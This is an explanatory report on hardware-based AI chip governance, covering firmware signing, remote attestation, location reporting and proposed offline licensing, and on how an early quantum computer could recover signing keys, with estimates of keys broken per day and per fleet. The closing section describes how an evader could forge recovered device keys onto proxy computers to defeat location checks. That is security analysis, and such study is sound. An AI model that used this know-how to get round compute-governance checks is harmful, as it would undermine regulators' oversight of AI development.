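# Which AI governance keys an early quantum computer would target first

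## The signing keys behind AI chip governance, and what a quantum computer does to them

AI chip governance is the attempt to set and enforce rules on artificial intelligence through the specialised processors that train and run it. The usual reason for working through hardware is that data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects and only a few companies design and make the advanced ones (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). Most of the schemes depend on digital signatures, which let a chip, its manufacturer or a regulator check who issued a message. A large enough quantum computer could forge the common kinds of signature by recovering the private keys used to make them. A machine that could do this at the key sizes now used in RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main families of signature,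 is called a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), and none exists today.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

A signature scheme uses a pair of numbers, a private key and a public key. The owner keeps the private key secret, computes the public key from it, and can give the public key to anyone. To sign a message, the owner combines the message with the private key to produce a short string of data, the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature was made with the matching private key and that nobody has altered the message since. Computing the public key from the private one takes a fraction of a second. The scheme is secure only if the reverse would take longer than any attacker could wait, as it would on an ordinary computer.

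To sign a long file, a signer first computes its hash, a fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash, so a signature on the hash serves as a signature on the file.

A public key is useful only to someone who knows whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder. The issuer's own public key needs a certificate too, and so on up to a root key, whose owner signs its certificate with that same key. Anyone checking signatures keeps a trusted copy of the root certificate and accepts any key that an unbroken chain of certificates connects to it.

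### Four mechanisms, and which of them exist

Current AI chips routinely verify their firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. The manufacturer signs each version with a firmware-signing key, and the chip will not run a version whose signature fails the check. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) cites NVIDIA's product documentation for the H100, a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most AI work), which lists both this check and rollback protection. Rollback protection stores the lowest acceptable version number in a counter that can only increase, so the owner cannot return to older firmware that the manufacturer once signed. Chipmakers built these features for ordinary security, but they matter to governance because a rule written into firmware holds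 only while the owner cannot replace that firmware.

Remote attestation is also in use. A chip sends a signed report of its identity and the software it runs for a remote party to check. The proof of identity depends on a device key, a private key unique to that chip. Intel runs a service that checks these reports from the H100 and the newer B200, and NVIDIA has its own. Most users today are customers confirming that a rented machine is genuine and unmodified, but a regulator could read the same reports.

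Location reporting is partly deployed. NVIDIA offers it through Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service introduced in 2025, rather than as a separate product. On 30 November 2026 the company said that it would require "neoclouds" (firms that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the service. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that, by NVIDIA's count, the service already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. No outside party has checked that number, and NVIDIA has not given a start date for the requirement or a list of the chips it covers (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026).

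According to NVIDIA, Fleet Intelligence uses a program on the host computer to collect measurements from the GPU. The measurements are signed using the GPU's own certificates, and an NVIDIA service compares them with the expected values. Fleet Intelligence offers this signed check only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It can also monitor Hopper chips such as the H100, but without the check.

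Signed evidence of this kind shows which chip is reporting and what firmware it runs, but the chip's location has to be measured another way. One method times the round trip of a message between the chip and a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that returns within a millisecond cannot have come from more than about 150 kilometres away. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University puts the accuracy of such timing at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News, which took the figure from Tech Times. Timing is of little use unless the reply is signed, because an unsigned reply shows only that some machine nearby answered, and that machine could be standing in for a chip on another continent.

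Offline licensing is still only a proposal. A chip with this mechanism would check, without a network connection, that it held a valid license signed with a regulator's license key, and would stop working if it didn't. O'Gara and colleagues treat it as an option if AI risks, or distrust of particular buyers, come to justify licensing chips. Petrie's best guess in 2024 was that a version delivered as a firmware update might be ready within a year for chips that already had the common security features. He could only guess because the details of chip architecture that would settle the question are not public.

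American law does not yet require any of the four. The Chip Security Act comes closest. As introduced in May 2025, it would have required exporters to fit advanced chips with location verification within 180 days of enactment, using methods "feasible and appropriate" at the time, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 0 in March 2026, but accounts of that version differ. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relies on a congressional press release, describes a requirement for location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, reports that the text did not require manufacturers to include location tracking or remote shut-off, and that it let some existing business practices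 count as compliance.

After the November elections the bill gained ground quickly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push to put it and other chip bills into the annual defence act. In early December the last senator whose consent was needed gave it, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to pass the defence act, which they have done every year for half a century. Eastland reports that the Commerce Department would have to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" on advanced chips that go abroad. If inventory monitoring alone is enough, as the "or" suggests, a manufacturer might comply without any signature from the chip.

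### One chip, from power-on to a valid license

The deployed checks and the proposed one form a sequence. Each arrow below leads to the next thing to check, and italics mark the key that made each signature.

On the chip: power-on → security processor's firmware (*firmware-signing key*) → main firmware (*firmware-signing key*) → usage license (*license key*) → the chip computes.

Verifying a chip remotely relies on a chain of signatures. The attestation key signs the attestation report, the device key signs the attestation certificate, the provisioner key signs the device certificate, the model key signs the provisioner certificate, and the root key signs the model certificate.

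The firmware part of the upper line describes how the H100 works now. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the startup order from driver code, patents, intercepted traffic and a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer, because NVIDIA keeps most of the firmware closed. Code fixed in read-only memory at the factory starts first and checks the firmware of a small security processor. On some boards, a separate security chip independently checks the same firmware. The driver on the host computer then gives the security processor the first piece of the GPU's main control firmware, along with the hashes, public keys and signatures needed to authenticate it. If the signature is valid, that piece starts and verifies the larger remainder. The manufacturer may use one signing key or several for these checks, and "firmware-signing key" covers them all.

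In Petrie's design, the verified firmware searches the chip's memory for a license, a small file that identifies one chip, contains a serial number and grants a number of clock cycles. His example grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which is just under eight days of use at 1.5 billion cycles a second. The firmware accepts the license if it identifies this chip, its serial number is higher than any already used, the allowance is a sensible number, and the signature matches the regulator's public key. It then records the serial number, so that the owner cannot use the license twice, and counts down the allowance. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another license.

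The regulator's public key is stored in the firmware file, so the manufacturer's signature on the firmware also stops an owner from replacing that key with another.

The lower line runs on somebody else's computer, and the chip can start without it. Petrie recommends that the regulator use it to confirm, before issuing more licenses, that the chip has used up its old ones and can no longer load outdated firmware. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 derives an attestation key from a secret in its fuses and measurements of its firmware, then signs its report with that key. The device key signs the certificate for the attestation key. NVIDIA's provisioning authority signs the certificate for the device key, and two more certificates lead up to NVIDIA's root. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case the driver has supplied a false one, and checks with an NVIDIA service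 whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. Then it compares the report's 64 measurement records with reference values, which NVIDIA publishes in signed files. The signatures on those files lead up to a different root certificate.

The device key and the attestation key each belong to a single chip. The rest are shared keys, meaning that many chips or many verifiers accept their signatures.

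### What Shor's algorithm takes in and gives back

In 1994, Peter Shor published an algorithm that computes a private key from the matching public key. Gershteyn and Alber (2026) state in *Quantum Horizon*, a study of the quantum threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, that a coin is exposed when its public key is visible. The same holds for a signing key on a chip.

An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key. Shor's algorithm finds them by looking for a repeating pattern. For example, suppose N is 15 and we choose another number, 7. Dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13, 1, then 7 again, so the pattern repeats every four steps. Raising 7 to half of four gives 49, and the numbers on either side of it are 48 and 50. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest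 that divides both 50 and 15 is 5, so the primes are 3 and 5.

For the N in a real key, which is hundreds of digits long, the pattern is too long for any ordinary computer to follow to its end. A quantum computer can put a huge range of powers into one combined state and use interference to find the length of the repeat, which an ordinary computer then uses to calculate the factors of N. If a starting number fails, the operator tries another. A variant of the method breaks elliptic-curve keys. There the public key is a point on a curve, reached by adding a known starting point to itself a secret number of times, and the secret number can be worked out from the repeating pattern.

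On the H100, only one engine inside the chip can read the device key, and a careful regulator would keep its license key in a vault. Both precautions stop an attacker from reading a private key, but Shor's algorithm computes it from the public key, which its owner has already given out. Petrie names theft and a corrupt employee as ways a manufacturer's key might leak. A CRQC would let an attacker obtain the key without access to the manufacturer and without setting off an alarm. Forged signatures would pass every check, since the check tests only whether the signature matches the public key.

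Hiding the public key offers chips little protection. Gershteyn and Alber estimate that 65 to 70% of bitcoins sit at addresses that show only a hash of the public key, which protects them until the owner spends. A firmware signing key lacks this protection because the host computer passes the public key to the chip along with the signature, so every owner of the hardware can obtain it. Longer keys don't add much protection either. Of the two curves Gershteyn and Alber compare, the one with 381-bit coordinates takes only a somewhat larger quantum computer to break than the one with 256-bit coordinates.

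Hash functions, by contrast, have no private key for Shor's algorithm to find. The best known quantum attack on them, Grover's algorithm, only reduces the number of guesses needed to about its square root. Finding an input that matches a given SHA-256 hash would take about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts instead of about 2<sup>256</sup>, which is still infeasible. Gershteyn and Alber cite an estimate that error correction would raise this to around 2<sup>166</sup> basic steps. Grover's algorithm weakens symmetric ciphers, in which both sides hold the same secret key, by about as much, and those with 256-bit keys stay out of reach. However, two parties often agree on a symmetric key through a public-key exchange, and an attacker who breaks the exchange gets the key. A sound hash also doesn't protect firmware once the signature is broken, because an attacker with the firmware-signing key can sign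 the hash of different firmware.

The timing is uncertain. The best machines of 2026 have 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and even the most optimistic recent estimate for breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key is nearly half a million. Gershteyn and Alber estimate the chance of a CRQC at about one in six by 2035 and about 60% by 2050. The 2035 estimate ranges from 8% to 24%, depending on how much weight expert surveys get relative to hardware projections.

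An early CRQC would probably also be slow. NVIDIA's monitoring service alone covers more than 100,000 chips, and each chip that can attest has its own device key, while there are few shared keys above the device keys. If the operator could recover only a few private keys a day, or fewer, which ones would be worth recovering?

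## How many keys an early quantum computer could break in a day

The number of private keys a quantum computer could recover in a day would depend on its size, its speed and the type of key. Nobody has built a machine that can do this, so every figure is an estimate. Researchers write out a circuit for Shor's algorithm, account for error correction on some assumed hardware, and calculate how many qubits the machine would need and how long it would run. Estimates published since May 2025 put the break time, the time one machine needs to recover one private key from its public key, at anywhere from 18 minutes to many years.

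### Qubits, Toffoli gates and runs

A physical qubit is a hardware component, such as a small superconducting circuit or a single atom held in place by a laser. Most of the estimates assume that one in a thousand operations on physical qubits fails, yet breaking a key takes tens of millions to billions of the most demanding operations. The machine therefore spreads each logical qubit, the reliable unit that the algorithm works with, over many physical qubits and repeatedly checks them for errors. One round of checks is called a cycle.

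The number of physical qubits needed for each logical qubit depends on the error-correcting code. *Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026) gives a simplified example using the surface code, the best understood of these codes. In that example, breaking RSA-2048 (RSA with a 2,048-bit public number) takes 4,096 logical qubits of 729 physical qubits each, or 3.0 million physical qubits in total. Errors in a logical qubit become exponentially rarer as its block of physical qubits gets wider, while the number of physical qubits grows only with the square of the width, so a slightly larger block is much more reliable.

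As a rule, the number of logical qubits determines how big a quantum computer must be, while its running time depends mostly on the number of Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate acts on three qubits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. Enough of these gates can carry out any ordinary arithmetic, which makes up most of Shor's algorithm. They take a lot of resources on an error-corrected machine because each one uses up specially prepared qubits called magic states, which the machine has to keep making.

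A run lasts from the first gate until the machine has measured all its qubits. One run is normally enough to break an elliptic-curve key, as *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) notes, but the RSA methods that use the fewest qubits need several runs.

### The estimates since 2025

For some years the standard estimate for breaking RSA-2048 was 20 million qubits and eight hours, from Gidney and Ekerå (2019), *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*. Gidney (2025), *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, cut the machine to 897,864 qubits but raised the time to 4.96 days. Much of the saving comes from approximate arithmetic. The machine works with remainders after division by many small primes instead of full 2,048-bit numbers, and adds up only the leading 33 bits of the result. It also stores idle logical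 qubits more densely, using 430 physical qubits for each, compared with 1,352 for each one in use. One run takes about 12 hours and gives part of the answer. Gidney expects to need 9.2 runs on average, allows for logical errors spoiling about 7% of runs, and rounds the total up to a million qubits and a week.

Google's March 2026 paper *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) describes two circuits for breaking secp256k1, the 256-bit elliptic curve behind Bitcoin's signatures. One uses 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other uses 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. Either would fit on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits. The running time depends on the speed of the control electronics, which the paper assumes need 10 microseconds to react at each Toffoli gate. It adds 50% for overhead.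 At 15 microseconds a gate, the two circuits would take about 23 and 18 minutes.

Other teams have reduced the number of qubits needed by assuming different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) describes a design for breaking RSA-2048 with about 100,000 superconducting qubits. Babbush and colleagues put its running time at nearly a month. They also note that each qubit would need links to ten others, some far away, and that the codes the design relies on still lack extensive simulations and efficient decoders.

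In October 2026, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues published an estimate in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* for cat qubits, a type of superconducting qubit that their company, Alice & Bob, works on. Ordinary qubits suffer bit flips, in which a 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse, and phase flips, which disturb the relation between the two. Cat qubits strongly suppress bit flips, so the error-correcting code has to correct almost only phase flips and needs far fewer physical qubits.

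Neutral-atom machines, a third approach, hold atoms in laser beams and can move any two next to each other, which makes it easier to use codes that link distant qubits. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, use codes that store about three logical qubits in every ten physical ones. Their fastest design would take 10 days to break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key, though they write "just a few days" in the abstract.

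In the table, keys per day is 24 hours divided by the break time, for one machine that never stops.

| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Break time | Keys per day | Main hardware assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney | RSA-2048 | 897,864 | 4.96 days | 0.2 | Superconducting; 0.1% gate error; 1 µs cycle; links between neighbours only |
| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit curve | under 500,000 | 18 or 23 minutes | 80 or 63 | As above |
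| *The Pinnacle Architecture* | RSA-2048 | about 100,000 | nearly a month | 0.03 | Superconducting; 1 µs cycle; ten links per qubit |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.3 | Cat qubits; 0.05% phase-flip rate; no bit flips; 1 µs cycle |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | 256-bit curve | 29,588 | 61.8 minutes | 23 | As above |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 610,530 | 1.25 hours | 19 | As above; extrapolated from the smaller design |
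| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit curve | about 26,000 | 10 days | 0.1 | Neutral atoms; 1 ms cycle; many gates in parallel |
| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit curve | 11,961 | 264 days | 0.004 | Neutral atoms; 1 ms cycle; one gate at a time |
| Cain and colleagues | RSA-2048 | about 102,000 | 97 days | 0.01 | Neutral atoms; 1 ms cycle; many gates in parallel |

The two smaller cat-qubit designs give the fairest comparison between key types, because one team applied the same assumptions to both. The machines are similar in size, but breaking the RSA-2048 key takes about 73 times as long as breaking the curve key. Each RSA run lasts nearly eight times as long, and the attack needs 9.6 runs on average, compared with about one for the curve key. The gap could be wider, because Pappalardo and colleagues reused their RSA components for the curve and describe their estimate for it as a rough upper bound.

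### Fast-clock and slow-clock machines

Babbush and colleagues call superconducting, photonic and silicon machines fast-clock because a cycle takes about a microsecond. Neutral-atom and trapped-ion machines are slow-clock, with elementary operations about 100 to 1,000 times slower. Atoms have to be moved together before they can interact, and reading out their states also takes time.

A slow-clock machine can partly catch up by running more operations in parallel, but that takes far more qubits. The Google team estimates that a nine-minute attack uses half a million magic states a second, and that each state takes up 50,000 qubit-cycles (one qubit busy for one cycle). With a 1-microsecond cycle, 25,000 qubits are enough, a small addition to a machine of half a million. With a 100-microsecond cycle, the same work takes 2.5 million qubits, and with the 1-millisecond cycle that Cain and colleagues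 assume, it would take 25 million.

The neutral-atom estimates show the same trade-off. Going from 11,961 atoms to about 26,000 cuts the time to break a 256-bit curve from 264 days to 10, because the larger machine can run 130 Toffoli gates at once. Breaking RSA-2048 with 11,000 to 14,000 atoms would take years at the least. Cain and colleagues also cite an earlier neutral-atom design that breaks RSA-2048 in about a week but needs 19 million qubits.

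The distinction may not last, because Cain and colleagues expect that faster readout, and atoms that keep moving instead of stopping and starting, could eventually cut break times to hours or even minutes. They say these techniques still need a great deal of work before they can be built into a complete machine.

### Why nine minutes a key does not mean 160 keys a day

The best-known figure in the Google paper is nine minutes, half the 18 minutes in the table. The first half of the attack depends only on the curve, so a machine can complete it in advance, hold the result, and run only the second half once a public key appears. This matters for Bitcoin because a payment reveals its public key about ten minutes, on average, before the network records it, and a thief has to finish within that time.

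An attacker has years to break a chip's key, because a public key stored on thousands of boards stays available that long. The number of keys broken per day therefore depends on the total work per key. Preparing the quantum state in advance doesn't raise that number, since the machine must prepare a new state for each key and the full cycle still takes 18 minutes, which allows about 80 keys a day. Using several machines on one key can shorten the wait but doesn't raise the output per machine. Babbush and colleagues cite a calculation in which 11 prepared machines break one key 6.5 times faster than one would, but 11 machines working on separate keys would break 11 times as many keys as one.

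Two other techniques, both from earlier work by Daniel Litinski, do raise daily output, but the Google team leaves them out of its main estimates. The first, state reuse, keeps the result of the first half of the attack and applies it to one public key after another. In Google's comparison of published methods, one run recovers nine keys this way. Reuse can save at most the first half of each later attack, so nine keys would take at least as long as five full attacks, or 90 minutes on the 18-minute machine. That is at least 10 minutes a key, or at most 144 keys a day. All nine keys must lie on the same curve, and the machine must avoid a fatal error for 90 minutes instead of 18, which requires somewhat stronger error correction. Gidney's RSA method cannot reuse work this way, because its arithmetic depends from the start on the number N in the public key, and every key has a different N.

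The second technique, batching, runs several attacks side by side and shares the hardest arithmetic among them. Each step of the attack on a curve includes a division, which takes far more computation than a multiplication. To divide by both *a* and *b*, the machine can calculate 1/(*ab*) once, then multiply by *b* to get 1/*a* and by *a* to get 1/*b*. Litinski combines the two techniques to reduce the number of Toffoli gates from roughly 200 million for a single key to about 50 million per key. But the machine must hold all the attacks at once, so batching needs many more qubits. In Google's comparison, batching nine attacks takes 27,000 logical qubits, nearly 19 times as many as Google's larger circuit. An early machine with barely enough qubits for one attack could not do this.

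### Splitting one attack into many small runs

Splitting an attack reduces the number of keys a machine can break, but makes the attack possible on a less reliable machine. The longer a run and the more qubits it uses, the more likely an uncorrected error is to ruin it. Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be*, measure this risk by a run's volume, its number of logical qubits multiplied by its number of Toffoli gates. They start from a recent design by Häner and colleagues with 1,457 logical qubits and 39.3 million Toffoli gates, little more than half of Google's 70 million.

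The best version of the split design replaces the single run with 102 runs, each using 1,246 qubits and 11.9 million gates. The largest has 3.87 times less volume than the single run, so the machine can tolerate a higher rate of logical errors. Together, the runs need about 1.2 billion gates, which would take about five hours per key at Google's pace of 15 microseconds a gate. One machine could therefore break fewer than five keys a day, compared with about 126 for the unsplit design, which takes under 10 minutes a run and succeeds 86% of the time. Because the split design fixes its runs in advance, several machines could share them.

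Guang and colleagues also show that an attacker cannot split an attack indefinitely, because a run that covers too few possibilities reveals almost nothing about the key. If the total volume of all runs is limited to ten times that of three baseline runs, splitting alone can make the largest run at most 1.86 times smaller. The rest of their gain comes from more efficient arithmetic, part of which uses six symmetries of secp256k1. P-384, a curve common in chips, has only two of the six. To test the method, the team simulated 563 complete key recoveries on an ordinary computer, and all succeeded.

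Splitting probably wouldn't shrink the machine much. The runs need only about 14% fewer logical qubits, and errors fall so quickly as blocks get wider that relaxing the error target fourfold saves only a little on each block. Splitting would mostly help an operator whose machine is almost reliable enough.

### From published sizes to the keys in chips

The detailed hardware estimates above cover nothing larger than RSA-2048 and 256-bit curves, but chips commonly use RSA-3072 and P-384, a curve with 384-bit coordinates. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) collects published estimates up to the end of September and lists the physical qubits and running time for RSA-3072 as "not estimated". The figures below are therefore extrapolations.

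*Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a circuit for breaking elliptic-curve keys of any length *n*. It needs 3*n* + 6⌊log<sub>2</sub> *n*⌋ + 19 logical qubits and about 1,056*n*<sup>3</sup>/log<sub>2</sub> *n* Toffoli gates. The number of point additions grows almost in proportion to *n*, and the number of gates per addition grows roughly in proportion to *n*<sup>2</sup>. Going from 256 to 384 bits raises the logical qubits from 835 to 1,219 and multiplies the gates by about 3.1. Google's circuits also need logical qubits in proportion to the key length, about 4.5*n*. If their gate counts grow as Luo and colleagues' do, breaking a P-384 key would take about an hour on a machine of about 750,000 physical qubits.

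For RSA-3072, Gidney estimates only the logical resources, which are 2,043 logical qubits and 19 billion Toffoli gates. RSA-2048 needs 1,399 logical qubits and 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, so RSA-3072 takes 2.9 times as many gates. Putting the larger numbers into his RSA-2048 layout gives about 1.2 million physical qubits and a break time of two weeks, or somewhat longer if the error correction isn't also improved for the longer runs.

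The next table applies the same two factors, 3.1 for the curve and 2.9 for RSA, to all three kinds of machine. These factors probably overstate the neutral-atom times a little, since those designs add numbers in parallel and slow down less as keys get longer.

| Extrapolated from | P-384 break time | P-384 keys per day | RSA-3072 break time | RSA-3072 keys per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting, surface code (Babbush and colleagues; Gidney) | 57 to 72 minutes | 20 to 25 | about two weeks | 0.07 |
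| Cat qubits, smaller designs (Pappalardo and colleagues) | about 3 hours | 7 | 9 days | 0.1 |
| Neutral atoms, parallel designs (Cain and colleagues) | about a month | 0.03 | about 9 months | 0.004 |

Longer keys slow the attacks on RSA and elliptic-curve keys by about the same factor, so the ratio between the two attack times hardly changes. On the cat-qubit figures, an RSA-3072 key would take about 68 times as long to break as a P-384 key.

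### What exists, and what the estimates take for granted

Today's machines are much too small for any of these designs. Cain and colleagues report that researchers have trapped 6,100 neutral atoms in one array, but without computing on them. Error-corrected computations have used about 500 atoms, with error rates low enough that adding qubits improves reliability. Another group has produced 360,000 optical traps but has not filled them with atoms. Nobody has combined these abilities in one machine. Recent experiments also took several milliseconds per cycle, while the estimates assume one millisecond.

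The fast neutral-atom figures also assume that many gates can run in parallel. The 97-day estimate for RSA-2048 needs 1,160 Toffoli gates at once, using a technique that researchers have designed for hundreds of simultaneous measurements but tested numerically on about ten. Some of the error-correcting codes come from work that Cain and colleagues had not yet published, and they call these estimates preliminary.

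The cat-qubit estimate makes the most ambitious assumption about hardware. It ignores bit flips, which in practice means that a qubit must go about 100 years without one. Pappalardo and colleagues also propose a much smaller test problem, a 512-bit discrete logarithm that an ordinary computer can already solve. Even that would need a bit-flip time of about two months, which they say is far beyond anything measured so far. If cat qubits reached a bit-flip time of only about an hour, they would need an extra layer of error correction, and the machine for RSA-2048 would grow to about 45,000 qubits, still small compared with the other designs. Doubling the assumed phase-flip rate has a smaller effect, raising the requirement to 25,673 qubits and 3.63 days.

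Google's surface-code design makes more modest assumptions, with error rates and connections like those of processors the company has already demonstrated at small scale. It still needs thousands of times as many qubits as those processors have. Its circuits were hard to check at first because Google withheld them for fear of misuse. The company instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Based on nine thousand random tests, the proof establishes that Google has a circuit of the stated size that correctly adds curve points on most inputs. It does not cover the number of physical qubits or the running time. In June 2026, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* presented public circuits with similar resource requirements, so the logical figures no longer depend on Google alone.

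In *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used software to check proofs about attacks on RSA-2048 and P-256. However, their gate and qubit counts come from older circuits that need more resources, and their analysis excludes noise and physical hardware. The newest designs, which need the fewest resources, have not had a comparable check.

The cat-qubit, neutral-atom and Google estimates all have contributors who work on the hardware in question and so have reason to favour it. But the estimates could also understate what these machines can do, because gate counts for breaking elliptic-curve keys have fallen quickly. According to Guang and colleagues, an open competition called ECDSA.fail has cut the product of qubits and gates for one point addition by 86%. RSA has had far more attention, and Babbush and colleagues suggest that the algorithms for breaking it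 may already be closer to their limit.

### Where "a few keys a day" holds

The number depends on the machine and the type of key. A fast-clock machine that matches Google's assumptions would recover 63 to 80 keys a day on a 256-bit curve and perhaps 20 to 25 on P-384, or nearly twice as many with state reuse. The same machine would take five days to break one RSA-2048 key and two weeks to break one RSA-3072 key. A slow-clock machine would break less than one key a day of any of these types, since even the fastest neutral-atom design takes 10 days for a key on a 256-bit curve.

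The smaller kind of cat-qubit machine would recover about seven P-384 keys a day. The 2019 design for RSA-2048 would recover three keys a day but need 20 million qubits. A cat-qubit machine with 610,530 qubits might recover about seven RSA-3072 keys a day, if both extrapolations behind that figure hold.

A fast-clock machine with too few logical qubits for Google's circuits might also fall in this range. Luo and colleagues' circuit for secp256k1 needs only 835 logical qubits, but about 2 billion Toffoli gates. At 15 microseconds a gate, it would take about eight hours, which gives about three keys a day on the 256-bit curve and roughly one on P-384. The paper does not analyse how many of the gates could run at the same time, so the true figure could differ. The first CRQC may well be a machine like this, since its builders could finish it before one large enough for the faster circuits.

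A few keys a day is therefore a reasonable guess for a small, early fast-clock machine attacking elliptic-curve keys, but probably too high for almost any machine attacking RSA. Attacking one type of key also delays attacks on the other. A surface-code machine would need two weeks to break a single RSA-3072 key, and a similar machine could recover about 300 P-384 keys in that time.

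## Whether forging the identities of millions of chips is feasible

An attacker who recovers one device key can impersonate one chip, so impersonating a whole fleet would require repeating the attack for every chip. The time needed, in days, is the number of chips divided by the number of keys all the machines together recover per day. At a few keys a day in total, forging the identities of millions of chips would take thousands of years.

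The division is correct, but it assumes the attacker needs a separate key for every chip in the fleet. Some attackers would need only about ten thousand keys, and one key would be enough against a verifier that never compares reports.

### How many chips there are

The five largest designers of AI chips (NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) had shipped about 20 million by the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI. NVIDIA made about half of them. The Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES expects shipments of another 15.8 million in 2026 and 26 million in 2027, as reported in 聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*. Adding the 2026 forecast to Epoch AI's total gives about 36 million chips by the end of 2026.

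The sum is rough because the two organisations may not count the same products, but their figures for Google's chips roughly agree. DIGITIMES' forecast for 2027 implies that Google will ship about 3.4 million in 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports about 800,000 from Google's main supplier, Broadcom, in the third quarter alone.

The 36 million figure counts chips delivered, not chips in use. According to the notes to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, some may still be waiting for installation, and the count doesn't subtract retired chips. Epoch AI expects retirements to matter little because the total has grown so fast that most chips are recent. Most of its 90% confidence intervals span about a factor of two.

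Many governance rules would cover only part of this fleet. Location checks tied to export controls, for example, concern chips outside the United States. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the country. If the number of chips is split the same way, about 10 million of the 36 million are abroad, so the main example below uses 10 million.

### The time needed for a whole fleet

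An NVIDIA H100 gives its certificate to anyone who asks it to attest. The certificate contains the device's public key, from which a CRQC could compute the private key. To impersonate the chip, an attacker could then create a new attestation key, certify it with the device's private key, and sign a report containing the reference values that NVIDIA publishes. A verifier would conclude that the report came from a genuine chip running approved firmware.

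Recovering the chip's own attestation key would be less useful, because a firmware update should replace it. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA burns the device key into the chip during manufacture, so it never changes.

The table shows how long one machine would take at three speeds. One key a day represents a small early machine. Twenty-three keys a day is the cat-qubit estimate for a 256-bit curve, and it also falls within the range extrapolated for P-384 on a machine like Google's. Eighty a day is the estimate for a 256-bit curve on Google's faster circuit.

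| Device keys to recover | 1 key a day | 23 keys a day | 80 keys a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 27 years | 14 months | 125 days |
| 100,000 | 274 years | 12 years | 3.4 years |
| 10 million | 27,000 years | 1,200 years | 340 years |
| 36 million | 99,000 years | 4,300 years | 1,200 years |

A slow-clock machine that needed a month for each P-384 key would take more than 800,000 years to recover 10 million of them.

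The fleet also grows much faster than any one machine could recover keys. Shipments of 15.8 million chips a year add about 43,000 chips a day, and the forecast for 2027 is about 71,000 a day. Keeping up with the 2027 rate would take nearly 900 machines recovering 80 keys a day each, not counting the chips already sold.

Keys also lose value as chips age. Epoch AI studied leading chips used to train the largest AI models and found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last such model trained on it. In that time, one quantum computer would recover about 1,400 keys at one a day, 33,000 at 23 a day and 114,000 at 80 a day. Even 114,000 keys would cover only about 1% of a fleet of 10 million chips.

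### One cluster is enough for an evader

Few evaders would want to forge 10 million identities, because someone secretly training a powerful model needs only enough chips for that model. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a design for circuits that disable a chip without a valid license, aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. The main adversary it considers is a well-funded group outside government, such as a secret project with a budget of a billion dollars. Such a project could afford 10,000 H100s, which would cost $340 million at their launch price of $34,000 each.

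Suppose the project moves 10,000 chips into a country where export rules forbid them. If the chips must report their location, their signed replies will arrive too late to have come from where the chips are supposed to be. The main weakness of this kind of check, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), is that anyone who extracts a chip's private key can let another device answer in its place. The project could recover the device keys of its own chips and load them onto ordinary computers in an approved country, and those computers would answer on time.

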